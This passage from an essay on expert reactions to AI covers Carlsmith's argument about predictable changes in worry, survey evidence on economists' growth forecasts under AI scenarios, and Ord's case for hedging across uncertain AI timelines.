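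Weber has since become more sceptical about using fear. In 2006 she suggested, with caveats, making the consequences of warming more vivid. By 2020 she thought it a bad idea to motivate people through fear or guilt, because people look for the quickest way to stop feeling them. Addressing climate change takes years of effort, and she reports that campaigns have done better by encouraging people to look forward to feeling proud of their part in the solution. If addressing AI also takes years of effort, a sudden fright may achieve little.

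### Carlsmith's surprise at models he expected

In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith describes this gap in his own thinking. He first heard about the danger of AI in 2013, later worked on it professionally, and found the argument strong enough to take seriously. But when he thought about nuclear war he imagined flames and charred cities, and when he thought about an AI catastrophe he pictured little more than tiny robots. He met many people in the field with the same problem, and writes that "their head was convinced, but not their gut". By "gut" he means their immediate emotional sense of what was going to happen.

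Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly and had no theory of why they would stall, yet when he first used one of the new models, he was surprised and became more worried. He reacted similarly on the question of whether we are living in a computer simulation. A friend remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he agreed. Months later he saw a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that he was in a simulation himself. He thinks the paper should hardly have affected him, because he would already have given a very high probability to seeing such a thing one day.

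Carlsmith considers this a mistake because someone with coherent beliefs has already accounted for the evidence she expects to see. She can still predict which way her mind will change. If she is 99% sure who won an election before she opens the newspaper, she should expect to become 100% sure. The 1% chance of falling to zero balances the 99% chance of a small rise, so the average of her possible later beliefs equals her current one.

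He imagines a future model with an 80% chance of being "scary smart". If it is, the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. The overall probability should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But because the model is still only an idea, someone might put the probability of catastrophe if it is scary smart at 20%, though she would say 50% with the model in front of her. Her total would then be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%.

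That error could cost her money. Suppose she agrees now to sell someone a ticket for $30 if the model turns out to be that smart. The ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the ticket looks worth $20, so she expects to gain $10. When the model arrives and frightens her, she thinks the ticket is worth $50 and wishes she hadn't agreed to sell it.

### How much more worried can someone expect to become?

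Carlsmith's essay also sets a limit on future alarm. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and a coherent person should give at most a 1/k chance that her credence in something will ever multiply by k. The ticket shows why:

1. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, so a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe is worth $1 to her.
2. She plans to sell it if her credence ever reaches 10%, when it will be worth $10. Otherwise she will keep it.
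3. If the chance of reaching 10% is q, her plan is worth at least q × $10.
4. Selling something for exactly what she thinks it is worth brings her no profit, so the plan can't be worth more than the $1 ticket she started with. Therefore q is at most 10%.

In general, if her credence is now p,

q × kp ≤ p, and so q ≤ 1/k.

The limit is severe for people who give very low probabilities. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a one in 10,000 chance that they will ever see evidence that raises their estimate above 0.2%.

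An even tighter limit applies to evidence that someone already expects. If she thought there was an 80% chance of a model as good as the one that arrived, seeing it can raise her credence by a factor of at most 1/0.8, for example from 1% to 1.25%. If she jumps to 10% just because the model is that good, she wasn't taking her own expectations into account. Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake.

The same mistake is hard to prove from the outside. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the median probability on the forecasting website Metaculus that a machine would match highly educated humans on a two-hour test by 2040 rose from 60% to 92% in about eight months. A coherent forecaster who started at 60% could have given such a rise a chance of up to 65% (60/92). A large shift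 in opinion after a new model therefore doesn't show that people had failed to think ahead, unless they had also said they expected the model.

Some people should expect to become more worried. The researcher Katja Grace suggested this example to Carlsmith. A passenger on a river boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. She will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and her risk will then rise to 10%.

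The same calculation works for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Suppose someone gives AGI an 80% chance and thinks it would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, with no risk otherwise. Her estimate of the total risk is 0.8 × 5% = 4%. It will rise to 5% if AGI arrives and she learns nothing else about its dangers, and fall to zero if it becomes clear that AGI isn't coming. She has an 80% chance of becoming more worried about something she considers very unlikely. A rise from 4% to 5% is a factor of 1.25, for which the limit is exactly 80%.

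But on her own view, she shouldn't expect to panic. A jump from 5% to 20% once AGI has arrived is a fourfold increase, so she should have given it at most a 25% chance. The pattern also depends on the clues about AGI's danger coming late. If they came early, someone who thinks AGI is probably safe should expect them to reassure her.

Carlsmith failed this test himself. In 2021 he published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the AI systems in question would exist by then. Together, these imply a risk of about 8% (5/65) once the systems exist. He soon realised that he would be far more frightened than that if he faced machines better than people at science and strategy, and he more than doubled the estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought a doubling less than 50% likely. He thinks it better to say "oops" than to defend an old number for the sake of consistency.

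The rule doesn't show whether the calm forecast or the later fright is the mistake. Someone who is afraid of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate today because of that. Carlsmith trusts his future reactions to AI more than his present ones because he will have seen more by then, but he says this is a judgement call.

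### Is calm evidence against the forecast?

Carlsmith once took his lack of fear as a sign that the arguments might be weak. He now gives it less weight, but he still thinks that people who say they believe something but neither feel nor act as if they do should stop and wonder. An economist may write 14% because a survey requires a number, while doubting the whole scenario for reasons she can't put into words. She would then not be underreacting, because her behaviour would fit what she really believes.

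Her calm counts against the forecast only to the extent that she would feel less calm if the forecast were right. People are calm about their own deaths most of the time, even though they know they will die. Suppose that 95% of people would feel calm about a remote danger that isn't real, and 90% would feel calm about one that is. Someone who gives the danger a 14% chance of being real and notices that she feels calm should then lower her forecast only to 13.4%. Calm would be better evidence in someone whose feelings had been reliable on similar questions, but Carlsmith's had been wrong about language models.

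Alarm is a similarly poor measure of probability if people feel nearly the same about a 1% chance of a shock as about a 99% chance. Fear can also make people avoid information. When researchers showed visitors at a state fair films about smoking and lung cancer, those who saw the most frightening film were less willing to have a chest X-ray, although they cut down on smoking more than the others.

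People can also be unmoved when they see a forecast capability for themselves. Carlsmith describes watching a machine do something that once sounded frightening, while sitting in the same flat with the same sore back, and concluding that this can't be what he was afraid of. Sometimes this is habituation, but sometimes the earlier fear was excessive. Carlsmith insists that a calmer future reaction should also count as evidence, because it would be unfair to trust his later self only when he is more afraid.

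### What people think about advanced AI

Nearly all the research on worry and precaution concerns laypeople facing floods, droughts or electric shocks. AI experts may be different. Weber expected climate scientists, because of their training, to rely on analysis more than the public does, and economists and AI researchers are at least as used to numbers. Carlsmith's account is evidence that professionals can have the problem too, but it is one man's recollection of himself and his colleagues.

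The research on dread doesn't clearly predict calm about AI either. An uncontrollable machine with new and catastrophic effects would have the qualities that alarm people about other hazards. Mandel's review suggests that people see AI as unusually dangerous. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The figure was 2% in a survey of 912 college graduates and 0.38% among *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. Both the superforecasters and the experts in each field put the risk from AI at just over five times the risk from nuclear technology.

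Experts have tended to fear nuclear power much less than the public does, partly because they are used to it. Familiarity doesn't seem to have reassured AI experts in the same way, since their median was slightly higher than the graduates'. They also don't seem to judge AI by one overall good or bad feeling. Mandel cites a survey of 305 technology developers, researchers and policy leaders about the changes they expected by 2035, in which 42% said they were equally excited and concerned, 37% were more concerned, and 18% were more excited.

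Mandel calls the basis of the agreement between experts and the public "obscure", and he doesn't assume that either group is right. Both may be overestimating the danger, and excessive caution could deprive people of a technology they need. His figures date from 2023 or earlier. They record what people said but not how worried they felt or what they did about it, so someone who answered 3% may have felt no worry.

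The flood researchers had better evidence because they could compare people's experience, expectations and the insurance they bought. A similar study of AI experts would record their timelines, the consequences they expect, how worried they are and what they have changed in their lives. If the more worried experts had done no more than calmer colleagues with the same forecasts and options, a lack of worry would be a poor explanation for the experts' inaction.

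## Capable AI may change the economy slowly

An economist may be calm about rapid AI progress because she has thought about its effects and expects most of them to take decades. She could then consistently forecast both extraordinarily capable AI and ordinary economic growth, and we would not need a lack of experience or worry to explain why she hasn't changed her retirement savings.

### What five groups expect

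Besides the 69 economists, Karger and colleagues surveyed 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants forecast the economy overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability. In that scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.

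The table shows each group's median forecasts, with the company employees and policy researchers combined as AI experts. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–29 | Same, if progress is rapid | Yearly growth, 2045–49, if progress is rapid | Participation in 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
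| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The economists' overall growth forecast is consistent with their forecasts for each scenario. Their median growth forecasts up to 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighted by the probabilities they gave, these average 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast. The researchers asked participants to reconsider contradictory answers, but the corrections changed the group figures only slightly.

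A forecast of 2.5% may also already include a sizeable boost from AI. Eight of the nine other forecasts that Karger and colleagues looked at, mostly from government agencies and banks, were between 1.9% and 2.1%. Economists cited an ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars as reasons growth might slow, so they may expect AI to offset these.

To explain why even very capable AI would add so little, economists most often said that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to show up in productivity figures. Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with only 24.2% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024.

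Modest economic growth can still come with large changes for individuals. Labor force participation was 62.6% in January 2025. Economists' overall forecast is that it will fall to 58.3% by 2050, but they expect 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. In that scenario, economists also expect workers' share of national income to drop from 55% to 45%, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71%. Someone who believes these forecasts has reason to think about what she owns and what her children study, even if she expects growth of only 3.5%.

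### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, collected forecasts of AI's effect on growth between 2025 and 2035. He concluded that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting up the *variance* of the economists' growth forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. For growth up to 2030, the parts are:

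| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Economists' growth forecasts typically differ by about 0.6 percentage points because of disagreement about AI's effects, and by less than 0.1 points because of disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Both differences are small compared with each economist's uncertainty about her own forecast.

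The result counts against Cunningham less than it appears to. An economist in the top quarter gives rapid progress at least a 20% chance, and one in the bottom quarter gives it 6.7% or less. If both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, this disagreement makes their overall forecasts differ by only about 0.13 points. If both expected 15% growth under rapid progress, the difference would be 1.7 points. Disagreement about pace has little effect on these economists' forecasts because most of them agree that pace has a small effect on growth. Cunningham's collection included people at AI companies, many of whom expect the effect to be huge.

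The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts a disagreement about which of the two will happen as a disagreement about effects. And two people may imagine different machines when they read the same scenario, which is a general problem with scenario questions. Karger and colleagues think these differences mattered little, because most participants who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower in robotics.

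### How slow tasks limit output

The main theoretical argument for slow growth is that a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part. Economists call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) applies it to software, which accounts for about 2% of the US economy. An unlimited free supply would therefore make Americans only about 2% richer.

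Suppose that AI makes half of all tasks free. Imagine 100 workers who make heating systems. Each system needs equal amounts of design and installation work, so 50 people design and 50 install.

1. AI learns to design at no cost. If the designers can't do anything else, output stays the same, because the installers were already fully occupied.
2. If all the designers retrain as installers, the number of installations doubles, and so does output.
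3. Output can't rise any further, however good the designs become, until something makes installation faster.

If the change takes ten years, a doubling works out at 7.2% a year. After that, this source of growth is exhausted.

The limit of a doubling depends on the fixed recipe of one design per installation. In most of the economy people can stretch a scarce task by using more of a plentiful one. Better designs might, for example, make each system quicker to install. Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero for a fixed recipe. A common assumption is 0.5, and for two equally important tasks the formula is then

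output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ design + 0.5 ÷ installation),

where both quantities start at 1. Unlimited design makes the first term zero and retraining raises installation to 2, so output is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. Fourfold growth over ten years is about 15% a year.

Both answers are far above the economists' forecast. With the fixed recipe, eliminating the labour needed for just a tenth of all tasks over ten years would raise growth from 2.4% to 3.5%. If AI only halved the labour needed for each task, it would have to do so for a fifth of all tasks. So bottlenecks can't by themselves explain a forecast of 3.5% in a world where AI surpasses people at most tasks. The economists must also expect firms to leave most of that ability unused for a long time, or to gain little from it.

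### Jones's weak links

The economist Charles Jones has done the most to quantify this argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which every task is a *weak link*, meaning that a limited amount of any one task keeps output finite even if every other task is unlimited. In their account of US history, automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least three percentage points a year faster. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, productivity growth in the private business sector since then would have been 87% lower. They estimated which tasks firms automated in each year by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

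They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the broad pattern since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. In both cases automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates for decades.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the time people need to check AI's work may remain another bottleneck.

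Jones also thinks weak links may bring AI's dangers sooner even as they delay its benefits. A chain fails when one link breaks, so an AI that is superhuman only at programming could do great harm if someone used it to attack banks or a virology laboratory. Expecting slow growth is therefore a good reason for an expert not to rearrange her savings around a boom, but it isn't a reason to dismiss warnings about misuse.

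The model's weakest point is its reliance on quantities that Jones and Tonetti estimate from earlier decades. Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that AI may change these quantities, for example by making it easier for scientists to find and combine existing work. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

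### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say they believe AI capabilities are already exploding, but they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they say this isn't a forecast.

People at AI companies often predict much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has spoken of 10–15% a year, and an Anthropic researcher who advises people to plan for an economy that doubles, apparently every year, in the 2030s. Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer we will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, we would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after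 30.

They don't dispute that standard theory allows such growth. They argue that it needs several things to go right together:

- Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
- Firms have to invest, and customers have to be able to buy the output.
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.
- AI has to automate research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

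Automation raises GDP growth less when people spend a smaller share of their money on automated goods. GDP growth is roughly the average growth of everything people buy, weighted by how much they spend on it. Suppose automated goods make up 30% of spending and their output grows by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is then 10.4%. But automated goods also get cheaper, and if their share of spending falls to 10%, total growth falls to 4.8%, even though their output still grows by 30%. The rest of the money goes to things like childcare, land and live music, which machines can't easily produce more of.

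Moll and Imas have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 12%, so the bet shows they are confident that growth won't explode but gives little evidence about their baseline of 4–5%. That baseline is higher than the 3.5% that the surveyed economists expect under rapid progress.

### The case for an explosion

Labour is normally the reason that investment runs into limits. A firm that buys a second lathe for the same machinist gains less than it did from the first. If AI and robots could do every job, a firm could buy the machinist too, and output would grow in step with the stock of machines. Growth would then be

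share of output invested ÷ capital needed per dollar of yearly output − rate at which capital wears out.

Replacing workers with machines removes the limit that the supply of workers puts on growth, but growth becomes explosive only if the machines are also cheap and productive, or if people invest much more. For example, suppose an automated economy invests 25% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year. If it takes $3.50 of capital to produce a dollar of annual output, the economy grows only 2.1% a year. If better machines reduce the capital needed to $1.75, it grows 9.3%, and at $1 it grows 20%.

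Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) think explosive growth from AI is plausible. They point out that an AI workforce can expand far faster than a human one, and that automating many tasks within a short period would itself cause a burst of growth. They considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks, and found none decisive. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives. Someone could accept that estimate and still expect ordinary growth until 2040.

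The other source of faster growth is research. If AI does the work of scientists, better ideas lead to better AI, which finds ideas faster. Research has weak links too, because experiments take time and equipment. But according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a recent model by Davidson and colleagues allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, work out what three different paths would mean for the US by the start of 2030:

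| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects, does 90% of them without a worker, and creates no new tasks for people. Firms respond by investing, so the capital stock becomes 56% larger than it would be without AI. Automated research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, because physical tasks slow research and discoveries take decades to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, since their model leaves out some of the ways research speeds up automation. The model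 also leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

Jones co-authored both this paper and the weak-link model, and all three scenarios assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5. Under that assumption, growth can be 2.4% or 15.4%, depending on how much work AI takes over and how quickly. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

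The headline figure of 15.4% also overstates the gap with the surveyed economists' forecasts, because it is the growth rate in the final year, while they forecast average growth over 2025–29. Over those five years, growth averages between 7% and 8% in the extreme scenario and about 3.6% in the substantial one. The economists' forecast of 3.3% under rapid progress is close to the substantial scenario's average, although the AI they were asked to imagine sounds more like the AI in the extreme scenario.

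### A model or an anchor?

The economists may have reached 3.3% by reasoning about adoption and bottlenecks, or they may have started from the familiar 2% or so and moved up a little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Karger and colleagues raise this possibility because the survey displayed past growth prominently next to the questions.

The economists' other answers allow a rough check. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the gain in productivity is approximately

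workers' share of income × share of work done with AI × gain on that work.

If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect the share of working hours that AI assists to rise by about 21 percentage points between 2024 and 2030. Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario puts the gain on each task at 0.45 in logarithms, or 57% more output. Together, these figures give a productivity gain of 0.6 × 0.21 × 0.45 = 5.7%, or about 1.1% a year over five years. The economists forecast productivity growth of 2.0% a year under rapid progress, compared with 1.0% recently, so the extra growth they expect is about what their adoption forecast implies.

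This is some evidence that the economists, at least as a group, used a model, but the gain of 0.45 comes from another paper. With the extreme scenario's gain of 0.80, the same hours would add 2 points a year. The economists seem to imagine AI helping people with a quarter of their work, whereas in the extreme scenario it does 30% of the work, mostly alone. They may also have anchored on the past when they forecast adoption, in which case the result would be wrong even if the calculation was sound.

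A separate panel of experts, surveyed in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts. Experts expect rapid progress to add so little to growth that a higher probability of it would barely change their overall forecasts, so the similarity need not be a sign of anchoring.

Researchers could get better evidence of anchoring by showing some economists a chart of US growth since 1980, others a chart that starts before the industrial revolution, and others no chart. If the forecasts followed the charts, that would suggest anchoring. The choice of history matters. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth published in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu argues that accelerating growth is normal over thousands of years and that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones.

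Researchers could also ask economists to forecast growth if AI does 10%, 30% or 60% of all work by 2030. Economists with a weak-link model should give forecasts that rise faster and faster as fewer human tasks remain, and should be able to name the tasks that hold growth back. Those who are anchoring would probably give three similar numbers. Following Moll and Imas, researchers could ask half the group how much richer the country will be in 15 years, which should be 68% for anyone who expects growth of 3.5% a year. Economists who have a model should also revise their forecasts when firms adopt AI faster than they expected. Bond yields may show whether investors are revising theirs.

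Even if the economists anchored on the past, they may be right. US growth has stayed close to 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification and the spread of computers, and anyone who predicted that either would change that rate would have been wrong.

### The call to "act now"

Economists are less calm than these forecasts suggest. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement warning that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could then transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and much faster. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The statement had nearly 2,000 signatures two days after publication, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's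 implications* (2026).

The signatories ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people. The statement contains no probabilities, growth figures or specific policies. Axios attributes its broad support to this vagueness. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reads the statement as an admission that the profession can't see what is coming.

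Signing it is consistent with forecasting 2.5% growth. Someone who gives rapid progress a 14% chance, and has little idea what would follow, can want governments to prepare for it. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, signed although he had earlier estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He worries that companies are designing AI to replace workers, which could hurt people even if growth barely changed. He has also told *Fortune* that recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption.

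John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objects to the second request. He thinks policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and is glad nobody tried to steer the steam engine's development. In terms of the earlier inequality, he doubts the measures would prevent much loss and expects them to cost a great deal. Korinek's reply to this kind of argument is that waiting for certainty "means arriving too late", because people may have only a few years to adapt to AI, whereas they had decades to adapt to steam and electricity.

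The signatories chose to sign, so they don't represent all economists, and a signature costs nothing. Karger and colleagues asked about specific policies, each with a price attached:

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefit of 75% of salary for 18 months after automation | 62.3% | 64.0% |
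| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Federal "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI | 34.6% or 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The paper's text reports economists' support for the Manhattan Project as 55.8%, but its chart appears to show 55.8% for AI experts and 34.6% for economists.

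Economists prefer policies that help displaced workers into other jobs, which makes sense if plenty of human tasks remain. But they don't judge policies only by their effect on employment, since the job guarantee was their least favorite policy even though they thought it would raise participation the most. The public's growth forecasts were almost the same as the economists', so the large difference between the two groups' views of the job guarantee must come mainly from something else, such as views about cost or the role of government.

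Participants gave their support without assuming any particular scenario, so a preference for retraining fits the future that economists consider most likely. Several of them doubted that retraining could keep up with rapid progress. Their combined forecasts for that scenario put the chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be in the labour force by 2050 at about 14%. A retraining grant would then be of little use to someone with no job to retrain for. Since rapid progress itself has a 14% chance, the chance of both is roughly one in fifty.

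## Uncertain timing can justify hedging

Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within her lifetime may not know what to do this year, because the best choice depends on when the change comes. A doctorate she starts now is probably wasted if it comes in 2028, but she would be foolish to give the doctorate up if it comes in 2045. When she can't tell which date is right, her best choice may be a moderate plan that does fairly well in both cases, even though such a plan can look like indifference to an observer.

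### How wide a reasonable forecast is

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for planning this way in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away.

Ord's first argument for such a wide range is that well-informed people disagree. Someone with a narrow range has to believe that the many equally capable people whose estimates fall outside it have almost no chance of being right. His second argument is that most of these people have wide ranges themselves. Among the leading forecasts that the research group Epoch AI summarised in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. When Ord wrote in March 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution gave a 28% chance of transformative AI during the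 current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% after that. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

The argument from disagreement depends on which forecasters count as equally capable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, describes an experiment in which several groups predicted AI systems' test scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and they were still underestimating it in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. This is a reason to trust some forecasters less, although skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting transformative AI. The result also supports earlier dates more than it supports a narrower range.

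Some forecasts have changed a lot since March. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers, would exist before 2029. In November, after METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that all the forecasters in their group, including Kokotajlo, now thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

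Other well-informed people did not follow them. Later that month, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave it about 20%, and his median for full automation is 2040. An outsider who can't judge between them still faces a wide range of forecasts.

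### Ord's advice

Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival, because that is when the world would be least ready. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety are betting on early arrival rather than hedging. He thinks they undervalue work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a field or training students.

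Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have any influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, even after allowing for AI.

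Whether a book is worth writing depends on the forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave a 60% chance that by January 2030 the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, and an 80% chance by January 2035. On his numbers, a book that became useless at that point would keep only 20% to 40% of its value, so it would have to be roughly two and a half to five times as good as a quick project to be worth writing. But his forecast also leaves a one in five chance that this won't happen until 2035 or later.

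Taking late arrival seriously also affects what people do now. By 2035 the leading companies may be different, and the US will have a different president. Ord therefore advises against tailoring plans to today's politicians and companies, following the daily AI news too closely, or making claims that will discredit the field if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

### Three plans

A simple example shows how a person can change her forecast a great deal without changing what she does. An emergency plan is worth 10 if AI comes early and nothing if it comes late. A long-term plan is worth nothing if AI comes early and 10 if it comes late. A mixed plan is worth 7 either way. If p is the chance that AI comes early, the emergency plan is worth 10p on average and the long-term plan 10(1 − p):

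| Chance that AI comes early | Emergency plan | Long-term plan | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 35% | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 65% | 6.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

The mixed plan is best whenever p is between 30% and 70%. Someone whose estimate rises from 35% to 65% has nearly doubled it but has no reason to change plans. If it then rises to 75%, a much smaller change, she should switch to the emergency plan.

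The result depends on the mixed plan being worth 7. If half the effort brought half the benefit, the mixed plan would be worth 5 and would never beat both of the others. A value of 7 means the first half of the effort brings most of the benefit. This is plausible for a government hiring its first few AI specialists, but not for a project that is useless until it is finished. If the mixed plan were worth 6, the range in which it beats both of the others would shrink to between 40% and 60%.

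Some people who campaign for a pause in AI development conclude that most changes in timelines don't matter. They think the danger is already close enough to act on, and that a plan that has to change with every new model was probably a bad plan. Sarma and colleagues argue more mildly that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 makes little practical difference to decision-makers, who should respond to the general shift towards earlier dates.

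That may be true of a government deciding whether to train AI specialists at all, but not of someone choosing a three-year project, which would be finished in time for 2030 but not for 2027. Kokotajlo and Erdil's disagreement shows both possibilities. They agree that the world needs a serious plan whether the probability is 20% or 50%, and that the US should stop antagonising China if it may one day need a treaty. But Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI unless companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

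### When waiting is worth its price

People can also hedge by waiting. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more *option value*. Suppose a lawyer is considering leaving her practice to work on AI policy. She couldn't go back, because her clients would find someone else. She would lose 6 units of value by moving, and gain 10 if AI comes early but nothing if it comes late. She thinks there is a 70% chance it comes early.

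1. If she moves now, she expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1.
2. Suppose she waits a year and then knows when AI will come. She moves only if it is coming early. The lost year reduces the value of her work to 9, so she expects to gain 0.7 × (9 − 6) = 2.1.
3. If she waits a year, learns nothing and moves anyway, she expects to gain only 0.7 × 9 − 6 = 0.3.

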